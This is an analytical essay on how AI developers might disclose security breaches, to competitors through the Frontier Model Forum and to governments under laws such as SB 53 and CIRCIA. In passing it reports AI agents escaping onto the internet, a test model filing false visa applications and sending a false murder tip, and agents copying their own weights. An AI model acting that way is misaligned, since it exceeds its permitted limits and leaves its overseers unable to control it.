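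They also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In their model, investors who have heard nothing still mark the shares down slightly, in case the company is hiding an attack. The markdown equals the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by the average loss from one. Managers disclose an attack only if it would cost less than this markdown, so the markdown is also the largest loss they will disclose. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that maximum, the maximum is twice their average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44% by 3.56%, the average loss from a hidden attack, gives a probability of about 40%. If the losses are not spread evenly, the probability could be as low as 20%.

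The researchers suggest on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that companies usually call an undisclosed attack immaterial but probably stay silent to avoid lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. But in their data, companies in high-tech industries, which they assumed face a higher risk of lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. These companies may fear being sued for concealment, or they may find and fix attacks faster. The researchers also found no undisclosed attack in which an enforcement agency had asked the company to keep quiet, so investigations do not explain the silence either.

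The 47 withheld attacks are a biased sample because they include only attacks that later became public. Customers and card companies exposed the theft of payment-card data from the retailer Target, and the hackers who stole LinkedIn's passwords published them to get help cracking them. A thief who copies an AI developer's training methods gives customers nothing to complain about and has good reason to stay quiet. Such a theft would probably stay hidden, so nobody can estimate its cost from these share prices.

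Keeping a breach secret also creates a risk of insider trading at listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November 2026. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on news of attacks they had withheld, but did so less where state law clearly required disclosure.

These studies are evidence about the cost of telling investors and the public. None of them measured the effect of a confidential warning to a competitor, so a developer that cites them as a reason not to tell its rivals is claiming more than they show.

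### How much silence the arguments justify

Lawsuits, lost customers and falling share prices are mainly reasons to avoid publicity. A private warning to a rival could lead to them only if it leaked or a regulator obtained it. The need to finish repairs and watch the intruder is a reason to tell few people, but a rival has a stronger claim than most to be told, because the same attacker may target it next.

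Telling rivals in particular about a breach risks giving away secrets and weaknesses. It could also make them race faster, and antitrust authorities may object to competitors exchanging such news. A state has a further reason for silence, since a warning may reveal how its intelligence services learned of the breach.

A developer can justify keeping a breach secret from its rivals briefly, while it removes the intruder and closes the way in. It should set the end date at the start, because there will nearly always be something left to investigate. OpenAI waited to learn more before it told Australia about the Medicare breach, and Kwon later called that a mistake. If the intruder is already attacking other developers, even a short delay is hard to justify.

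The developer can also permanently withhold some details, such as the contents of stolen research and the names of affected customers. Once it has secured its own systems, it has much less reason to withhold the intruder's method and the indicators of compromise. If its own agents broke into a rival, it should tell that rival immediately, since the rival may not know it has anything to repair.

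## The case for telling a closed circle of competitors

Competitors that face the same attackers have a reason to warn one another in confidence. If the first target tells the others what it saw, the attacker has to prepare a new route for each break-in, which takes more time and money. A confidential warning can also go out earlier than a public one, while the facts are still uncertain, and can include more technical detail.

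If OpenAI had told other developers in late May 2026 that one of its agents had reached the internet, Anthropic might have found its own incidents two months sooner. But a company can give such a warning only after it recognises the danger, and OpenAI missed the significance of that episode.

### How a warning travels

American industries began setting up centres for sharing security warnings after a presidential directive called for them in 1998. Financial companies opened one of the first in 1999, and the US government proposed one for AI in 2025.

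Suppose a developer's security staff notice that a contractor's account has logged in at night from an unfamiliar server and started copying files. They block the account and record the server's address, the signature of a program the intruder left behind, and the intruder's route from the account to the file store.

Before sending anything, the staff remove whatever would identify the company or reveal its work, including the contractor's name, the names of internal machines and the titles of the copied files. A rival would be more interested in a folder named after an unreleased model than in the attack. The staff keep the address, the signature and the route.

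The developer then marks the warning under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that specify how widely recipients may share a message. A British government agency devised the protocol in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. The current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
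| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The developer in this example might choose Amber+Strict, which lets its rivals' engineers act on the warning but not forward it to customers. The labels have no legal force of their own. Someone who ignores one may lose the group's trust and stop receiving warnings, but the sender can sue only if the members have also signed a contract.

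Analysts at the sharing centre check the indicators and compare them with reports from other members. Without this check, members might block an address that belongs to a large cloud provider and cut off thousands of harmless users. The centre then sends the warning to its members without naming the victim, often in a format that security software can read directly.

Each recipient searches its past logs for the address and the signature, blocks both, and checks whether a contractor's account could open the same route into its own systems. These checks take very little time. A match means the attacker has probably been in the recipient's systems too. If the recipient reports the match, the first victim may learn about a second server or an entry point it had missed.

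A description of an attacker's method stays useful longer than a server address, because the attacker can rent another server in minutes but needs skill and effort to change methods. Anonymity protects victims less well among AI developers than among banks. A warning from one of several thousand banks reveals little about its source, but in a group of half a dozen developers, a recipient that knows who employs a contractor mentioned in the warning can probably guess the victim. A small circle therefore depends more on contracts and trust. It also depends on members contributing warnings as well as receiving them, though they may have little incentive to contribute.

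### Spectre and Meltdown

Large technology companies have kept a far bigger secret together. In June 2017, Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used products, told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about the weaknesses later named Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program can use those traces to work out data it should not see, such as passwords.

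No company could fix this alone, because chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud providers all had to change their products. Cloud providers had particular reason to worry, since one customer might read another's data on a shared machine. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete for cloud customers, prepared fixes under the same embargo for about seven months. They planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but published on 3 January, after outsiders noticed odd changes to the public code of the Linux operating system and the press worked out much of the rest.

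Many organisations that needed the warning got it late or not at all. Joyent, a smaller cloud company, had to catch up with competitors that had had months to prepare. The developers of OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, heard nothing, and the developers of FreeBSD, a similar system, heard only in late December. The US government's computer emergency team learned from the public announcement. According to the Wall Street Journal, Intel had by then told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Some security specialists thought that the Chinese government had probably learned of the flaws through these companies, but no evidence emerged that it had used them.

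The seven-month embargo on Spectre and Meltdown shows that rivals can keep a secret when each needs the others' work to protect its own customers. The choice of members also affected competition, because companies outside the circle were exposed for longer and looked less competent to their customers when the news came out. Seven months would be far too long after a breach, because a breach involves an attacker who is already at work, whereas nobody was known to be exploiting Spectre or Meltdown during the embargo.

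An embargo normally ends when a fix is ready, but some flaws in AI models may never have one. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) explains that these flaws come from the interaction of training data with the training algorithm. Removing one may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or be impossible. Developers that tell each other about such a flaw in confidence need to agree on a publication date at the start, or the embargo could last indefinitely.

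### Pepsi's warning to Coca-Cola

In May 2006, Pepsi received a letter in a Coca-Cola envelope. The writer, who used the name "Dirk", claimed to work at Coca-Cola and offered to sell its confidential information. Pepsi gave the letter to Coca-Cola, which called the FBI. An undercover agent bought documents and a sample of an unreleased Coca-Cola drink, and the FBI arrested three people in July. One of them, Joya Williams, was an assistant at Coca-Cola's headquarters. A court sentenced her to eight years in prison.

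Pepsi did not need a sharing centre to warn Coca-Cola about a letter offering its stolen trade secrets, and the warning revealed nothing about Pepsi's own security. Pepsi also had selfish reasons to forward the letter. Buying stolen trade secrets is a federal crime, the offer might have been a trap, and Coca-Cola's recipe would probably have been of little use to a company whose customers preferred Pepsi.

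An AI developer would find a similar offer more tempting, because a rival's training methods could save it months of work and it could use them without anyone outside noticing. The legal danger and the sensible response are much the same, though. Pepsi's decision is a good precedent for a developer that finds signs of a rival's breach, but it offers little evidence about whether a developer will tell rivals about its own.

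### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI developers already have a closed circle. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, March 2025) reports that all the Forum's member firms agreed to exchange information voluntarily, and only with one another. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

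- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get into models without permission or to manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they work, and the indicators of compromise.
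- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum allows members to use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all connected with safety or security. These include detecting threats, preparing for incidents, testing models, improving safeguards and writing internal safety policies. Members may use the information in model development only to improve safety, for example by creating training data that closes a known gap. If one member disclosed a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, the others could test their own models for it but could not use the disclosure to plan a competing product.

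These limits partly answer the objection that a warning gives away secrets. But they would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's approach works cannot forget it, and nobody could easily prove that the knowledge influenced a later decision. The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement do not explain how misuse would be detected or punished.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling prompts about biology and hacking that could serve both good and harmful ends. In May the Forum credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms, but it gave no figures and identified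 no attack that a warning had stopped. It was also describing its own work, so its reports are reasonable evidence that members use the channel but weak evidence of how much it helps.

#### Whether a member has to disclose a breach

Nothing in the Forum's public descriptions of its agreement requires a member to tell the others that it has been breached. A breached member may share the attacker's methods and indicators, which fall under the threats category, without revealing whether the attack succeeded, or it may stay silent. The Forum appears to have published only summaries of the agreement, so the full text could contain a stricter duty, but that would be hard to reconcile with an arrangement the Forum calls voluntary.

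The gap matters most after a theft of weights, because other developers could not learn from indicators of compromise that somebody holds a copy of a powerful model and might use it to attack them. The theft of a model with dangerous abilities might fit the Forum's category "capabilities of concern", but the examples in that category cover only the abilities and not who has obtained them.

The same category includes model autonomy, so OpenAI could probably have used the Forum in May 2026 to report that an agent had reached the internet, though it is unknown whether it did.

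### Sharing about distillation

The best-documented use of the Forum is to detect distillation. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to train models on the outputs of American ones without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

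Sharing helps because each developer sees only part of the activity. Someone who wants to copy several models can open accounts with several companies, and an account that looks ordinary to one may match a pattern that another has already blocked. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, whose list of useful details to share includes account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other its text.

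The cooperation seems to have stopped at detection. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had declined in April to discuss the arrangement specifically but had said that his office monitored collaboration in AI.

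Distillation is probably the easiest subject for such a circle to discuss. All three companies lose sales to the copies, the suspected culprits are outside the group, and a developer can report suspicious accounts without admitting a security failure. US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit, according to one unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have much more to hide, so the distillation exchange does not show that such a developer would tell its competitors.

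### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide customers or agree to restrict what they produce. An exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement, and private plaintiffs can claim triple damages. Company lawyers therefore tend to be wary of letting engineers talk to their counterparts at a rival.

In an April 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns (Braverman, 2014, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*). According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, they meant technical information, such as indicators and defensive measures, rather than prices, costs, output or business plans. The National Law Review notes that they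 also warned companies not to use the sharing as a cover for limiting competition. The statement sets out how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. It does not bind private plaintiffs or protect against claims under privacy law.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. The sender must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. According to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), companies also keep any trade-secret protection or legal privilege for the information they share, and federal agencies can use it only for cybersecurity.

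The Act seems to fit an ordinary breach well. Its definition of an indicator includes methods of getting past security controls and descriptions of the information an intruder took. A hacked developer could therefore probably tell its rivals how the breach happened and what it lost without breaking antitrust law. Distillation is a harder case, because the copier may do nothing more than ask a model questions through accounts that look normal.

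The Act may not last. Congress wrote it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed in October 2025 and again early in 2026. Congress revived it temporarily each time, and the February renewal applied retroactively, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that Congress extended the Act again in September. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over concerns about free speech.

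The Act's current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would keep the Act in force until 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A lapse would not make warnings illegal, since the 2014 statement would still apply, but it would give cautious lawyers another reason to delay them.

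#### A bill for AI

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July 2026 to extend similar protection to AI. The bill would let companies exchange information about a list of AI security risks, including theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It counts copying model weights as unauthorised access. Companies would have to show that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and recipients would need internal controls to prevent the information from being used for other purposes.

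The bill would not cover every breach. If a criminal gang with no link to those four countries stole a developer's training methods, the developer would have to show that the theft created a substantial risk of one of the listed serious harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The developer might still be able to rely on the 2015 Act. Sharing under the bill would also be voluntary, so a developer could still keep a breach secret.

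According to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a September Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. It had not become law by early December.

### The dispute over a waiver

Much of the public argument about antitrust concerns cooperation to slow AI development rather than to disclose breaches. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on developers to slow the most advanced AI work so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

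Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The same day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Canadian AI company Cohere competes with these developers and so has its own interest in the matter. Its co-founder, Aidan Gomez, objected that a small group with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology under a waiver.

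The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI. He added that any frontier developer that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of a panel of antitrust experts chosen by the Chamber. Most opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance from the agencies would help.

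Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an agreement to slow down development raises serious antitrust questions because it resembles an agreement to restrict output. A warning that an intruder is using a stolen contractor account does not resemble such an agreement. Mondaq similarly places threat indicators and incident reports close to ordinary cybersecurity sharing, and discussions of model capabilities and release dates closer to what antitrust law forbids.

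Even so, Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears as a central reason for not cooperating more. The legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and an official opinion on a specific plan can take months. The article was written by people who helped shape the Schiff and Banks bill, so they have a stake in this explanation. It also acknowledges that rivalry may hold companies back. A company that would rather not discuss its breach can use antitrust law as an excuse, and the lack of requests for a meeting with Woodward suggests that the problem may have been less urgent than the companies implied.

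A developer can avoid most of the danger by limiting a warning to facts about the attack and letting each recipient decide alone what to do. The risk rises if the recipients then agree to delay their next models or to refuse service to the same customer. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation. He mentioned export control law as well as antitrust law, so an antitrust waiver would not remove every legal doubt.

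### Developers outside the circle

Most companies that could use a warning, or provide one, are not in the Forum. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup. Hugging Face was therefore not a member in July 2026 and could not use the Forum's channel to ask the major American developers about the server name it had found.

In a small group, fewer companies can leak a warning, and people share more with those they know. But attackers can turn to companies outside the group, which may have weaker defences and still hold the larger developers' data. Spectre and Meltdown also showed that early access to a warning can become a commercial advantage, which gives existing members a bad reason to keep the group small.

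Developers that publish their models' weights can still belong to the circle. Meta is a member and has published the weights of many of its models. These developers have less to fear from the theft of a finished model, because anyone can download it, but they still need warnings about intruders who steal unreleased work, poison training data or tamper with the published files. A tampered file could spread to everyone who downloads the model, including the developer's rivals.

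No Chinese developer is a member, and in the distillation exchange Chinese developers are the suspects. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models, so the two companies seem unlikely to share indicators in confidence. A Chinese member might also have to report a secret flaw to its government before anyone had fixed it, because Chinese rules have since 2021 required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. American members can also face government demands for information, though not under an equivalent rule. Excluding Chinese developers protects the circle's secrets, but those developers then get no warning about criminals or runaway AI agents that threaten both sides.

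The Forum said in its February update that it planned to widen the arrangement through a trial of voluntary sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it added that it was exploring ways to share with governments. It does not appear to have named an outside participant by early December. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also planned a separate body to set safety standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That could leave the three largest developers with an even smaller circle of their own.

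The Forum could admit more companies without telling all of them everything. Under Amber+Strict, a breached developer could send the full method to a few rivals, and under Green it could send the indicators to any company that runs the same software. Smaller developers could then search their own logs, while the details that a competitor or an attacker could exploit would stay with those few rivals.

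## The case for reporting to government first

The Frontier Model Forum can ask a breached member to disclose the breach but apparently cannot require it to, and companies outside the Forum may not be told. A government can require disclosure and can warn companies outside the Forum. Supporters of telling the government first want a breached developer to report in confidence to a public authority, which then decides whether to warn rivals and what to tell them. The developer does not have to judge which competitors it can trust, and the competitors may never learn which company was breached.

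### What an authority can do with a report

Suppose the developer whose contractor account was stolen sends an agency the intruder's server address, the method and a list of what was taken. The agency compares the address with reports from other companies and with intelligence it could not show them. If the same server has been probing two other developers, the agency can warn both that day, giving them the address and the method but not the list of losses.

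Comparing reports from different companies is probably the most useful thing a government agency could do with them. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half the evidence about the July 2026 intrusion, and an agency with both halves might have matched them before the companies did. But the agency would also have needed a report from OpenAI, which did not yet know that it had anything to report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines how nine American industries report accidents. In one example, the aviation regulator's reporting systems capture an estimated 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports arrive through one channel, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% already filed by others. The study leaves out security breaches, and the comparison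 makes the case for reporting look stronger than it is, because collisions with wildlife, unlike breaches, don't embarrass anyone.

An authority can also hide the source better than a small circle of developers can, because an agency's warning might have originated with any company in the country, a foreign ally or the agency's own spies. This protection fails if the attack method points to one company, for example because only that company uses the software involved. A victim that suspects a competitor, as Hugging Face did, can report to the agency without alerting the suspect. Because the information passes through the agency, competitors never have to talk to each other, which removes much of the antitrust concern.

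Finally, a law can compel a company to report a breach it would prefer to keep quiet. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that hides its breach still benefits from everyone else's warnings. If every developer must report, the burden no longer falls only on the honest ones.

Relaying warnings through government works in some settings. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says it sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 to organisations with early signs of a ransomware attack, often before the criminals had locked any files. Many of the tips came from private researchers. However, these organisations wanted the warnings, and the people who supplied the tips had no failings of their own to disclose.

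### Five sets of reporting rules

Several governments already require some reports, or plan to. The table compares the rules most likely to matter to a frontier developer.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Does anyone have to warn competitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Access to or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass reports to other agencies | No; an anonymised annual summary begins in 2027 |
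| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's list | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Appears similar to California's | No |
| Security chapter of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents, including a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights | 5 days for such a breach; 2 to 15 days for other incidents | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | No |
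| US rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), as proposed | A substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests; strict limits on use by regulators | Yes, CISA must pass on anonymised indicators of continuing threats |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Incidents above set thresholds, such as a direct loss of 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most companies; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, its regulator and the police | Officials must protect trade secrets | No |

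Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that California's reporting channel is open to the public as well as to developers. An employee or a customer could therefore report an incident that the company had not reported.

The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whether or not they have signed the voluntary European code. Those that sign agree to comply by following the code's definitions and deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

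Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 but left the details to CISA, which proposed a rule in April 2024. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. No final rule appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, so the reporting duty does not yet bind anyone. AI is not one of the sixteen sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, but a large AI developer would probably fall under the information technology sector.

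Other duties depend on what the intruder took. If the loss includes Europeans' personal data, the company usually has 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. American defence contractors have the same time to tell the Pentagon about an intrusion into systems that hold certain military information, and listed companies must tell their investors about any material breach. If the intruder takes only model weights and research, the duty to investors may be the only one of these that applies.

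### Stolen weights, and nobody hurt

Suppose a developer confirms that an unknown intruder has copied the weights of its best released model, but nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone yet.

In California the developer has nothing to report. The definition of a reportable incident in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers unauthorised access to weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). The categories for catastrophic harm and loss of control also require that harm has already happened.

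The faster deadline does not close this gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that developers must report sooner when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury, but only if it qualifies as a critical safety incident, which this one does not. It might qualify without any injury, under the law's category for deception, if the developer's own model had copied the weights by deceiving the people overseeing it.

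If someone used the stolen model to hurt a person six months later, the developer would have 15 days from discovering this to file its report. By then the intruder's servers and methods would have changed, and a warning would be of little use to rivals.

New York's law probably treats the theft of weights the same way. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered such a theft if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's law, and the amended definition appears to include the same condition about death or injury. New York kept its shorter deadline, but the deadline applies to a narrower set of events.

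Under the European code, the developer would have until Sunday to send the AI Office a first report. The code lists the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have to report it even if no one had been injured. The duty to report is less certain if the stolen model is unreleased, because the AI Act mostly regulates models that a company has put on the European market.

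CIRCIA would set an earlier deadline, 9 a.m. on Friday, if CISA adopted its proposed rule unchanged. A substantial loss of confidentiality would trigger a report, and a copied set of weights would almost certainly count.

A Chinese developer would have four hours, until one o'clock on Tuesday afternoon, to report the theft if it met a threshold. One threshold is a direct loss of five million yuan (about $700,000), far less than a frontier model costs to train. But the developer would still have its own copy of the model, so officials would have to decide whether the theft caused a "direct" loss at all. With so little time, a prudent company would probably report the theft before that question was settled.

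An American developer could therefore have its most valuable model stolen and not have to tell its own government, unless the intruder also took personal data or military information. If it had signed the EU code of practice and sold the model in Europe, it would have to report the theft to EU regulators within five days. It could still tell the FBI voluntarily, as Hugging Face did, but OpenAI chose not to in 2023.

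### Washington in late 2026

The federal government has announced a good deal of machinery that could receive such a report. None of it clearly requires one.

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed the AI-ISAC, a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security that would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. The centre does not appear to have opened as of early December 2026. Its stated purpose suggests that it would mainly protect the banks, hospitals and power companies that use AI. Developers would be obvious members, but the plan does not require them to report breaches to it.

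The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, told the Treasury to set up a second body, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", within 30 days, together with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and willing companies. It is tasked with coordinating the search for software flaws, checking the results and distributing repairs. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported the launch in July. This appears to be the same effort that the National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* calls the Gold Eagle Initiative. A developer could use the clearinghouse to report an unpatched flaw that let an intruder in, but a breach through a bribed employee would involve no software flaw for it to repair.

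The same order called for a voluntary framework under which developers let the government test powerful models before release. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the framework's final version had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. The White House showed companies the document at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory.

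#### The accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments: controls that monitor models and stop them from hacking into other systems, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

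Under all four commitments, information goes up within a company or to an auditor the company hired. None calls for breach reports to the government or another signer. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise their own antitrust concerns.

The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), they must form their safety teams, hire auditors and draft cybersecurity plans by 31 December, and their board committees must meet by the end of January 2027. The listed items do not include breach reporting, though a cybersecurity plan could cover it.

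#### The task force

Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force's first formal act was to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

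The task force's strongest statement on reporting came a few days after its creation. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had filed 20 false visa applications during testing, and police in Philadelphia had received a false murder tip from another Anthropic test. The task force responded that notification was "not optional" and that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the full statement, which included no law requiring disclosure and no penalty for failing to disclose.

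Clayton described the matter differently eight days later, saying that the task force was still developing a reporting process and considering whether to make it mandatory (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The October statement is therefore best read as political pressure, which can be effective with companies that want government contracts and fear regulation. But the statement was about models that harm outsiders, so a developer whose weights had been stolen could plausibly argue that it did not apply.

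#### Guidance that depends on the culprit

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to meet any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, and to volunteer details of "control incidents" and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

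A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the AI system causes the trouble in a control incident, rather than being the target as a system is in an ordinary cyber incident. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not count it as a control incident, because somebody did instruct the agent.

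If an agent copies its own weights to an outside server unprompted, the guidance directs the developer to report to NIST and the NSA. If a hacker copies the weights, or tricks the agent into doing so, the developer is directed to report to CISA, and only if another law requires a report. The developer may not know which has happened, just as Hugging Face could not tell what instructions its intruder had. A single form that went to all three agencies would spare the developer from guessing.

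#### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would turn many of the accord's promises into law, including internal risk management and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security step in when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. That would cover a runaway agent but not theft by a person. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing before release. The Schiff and Banks bill would protect companies that share information voluntarily. Congress had passed none of these by early December.

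Australia may move sooner. Its government wants developers to report incidents with runaway agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). The government hoped to introduce the legislation before the end of the year. If developers sent both reports at once, the victim would not have to wait for officials to pass on the message, which is a weakness of going to government first.

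### Designs for a clearing house

The most detailed proposal for an AI clearing house comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues set out a process for reporting that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to design a weapon. A "finder", who might be a developer, an auditor or an independent researcher, sends the evidence to a "coordinator" in government. The coordinator checks it and forwards serious reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can prepare for the danger. Reporting could be voluntary, mandatory or a mixture.

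O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the idea from the way security researchers report software flaws, and it would extend fairly naturally to breaches. If somebody steals a model that can find flaws in banking software, the banks need much the same warning as if a developer had released it. The coordinator could tell them to expect such attacks without saying which model the thief has. But the voluntary version would probably work less well for breaches, because a breached developer is reporting its own failure, while someone who finds a dangerous capability has usually done nothing wrong and may be proud of the discovery.

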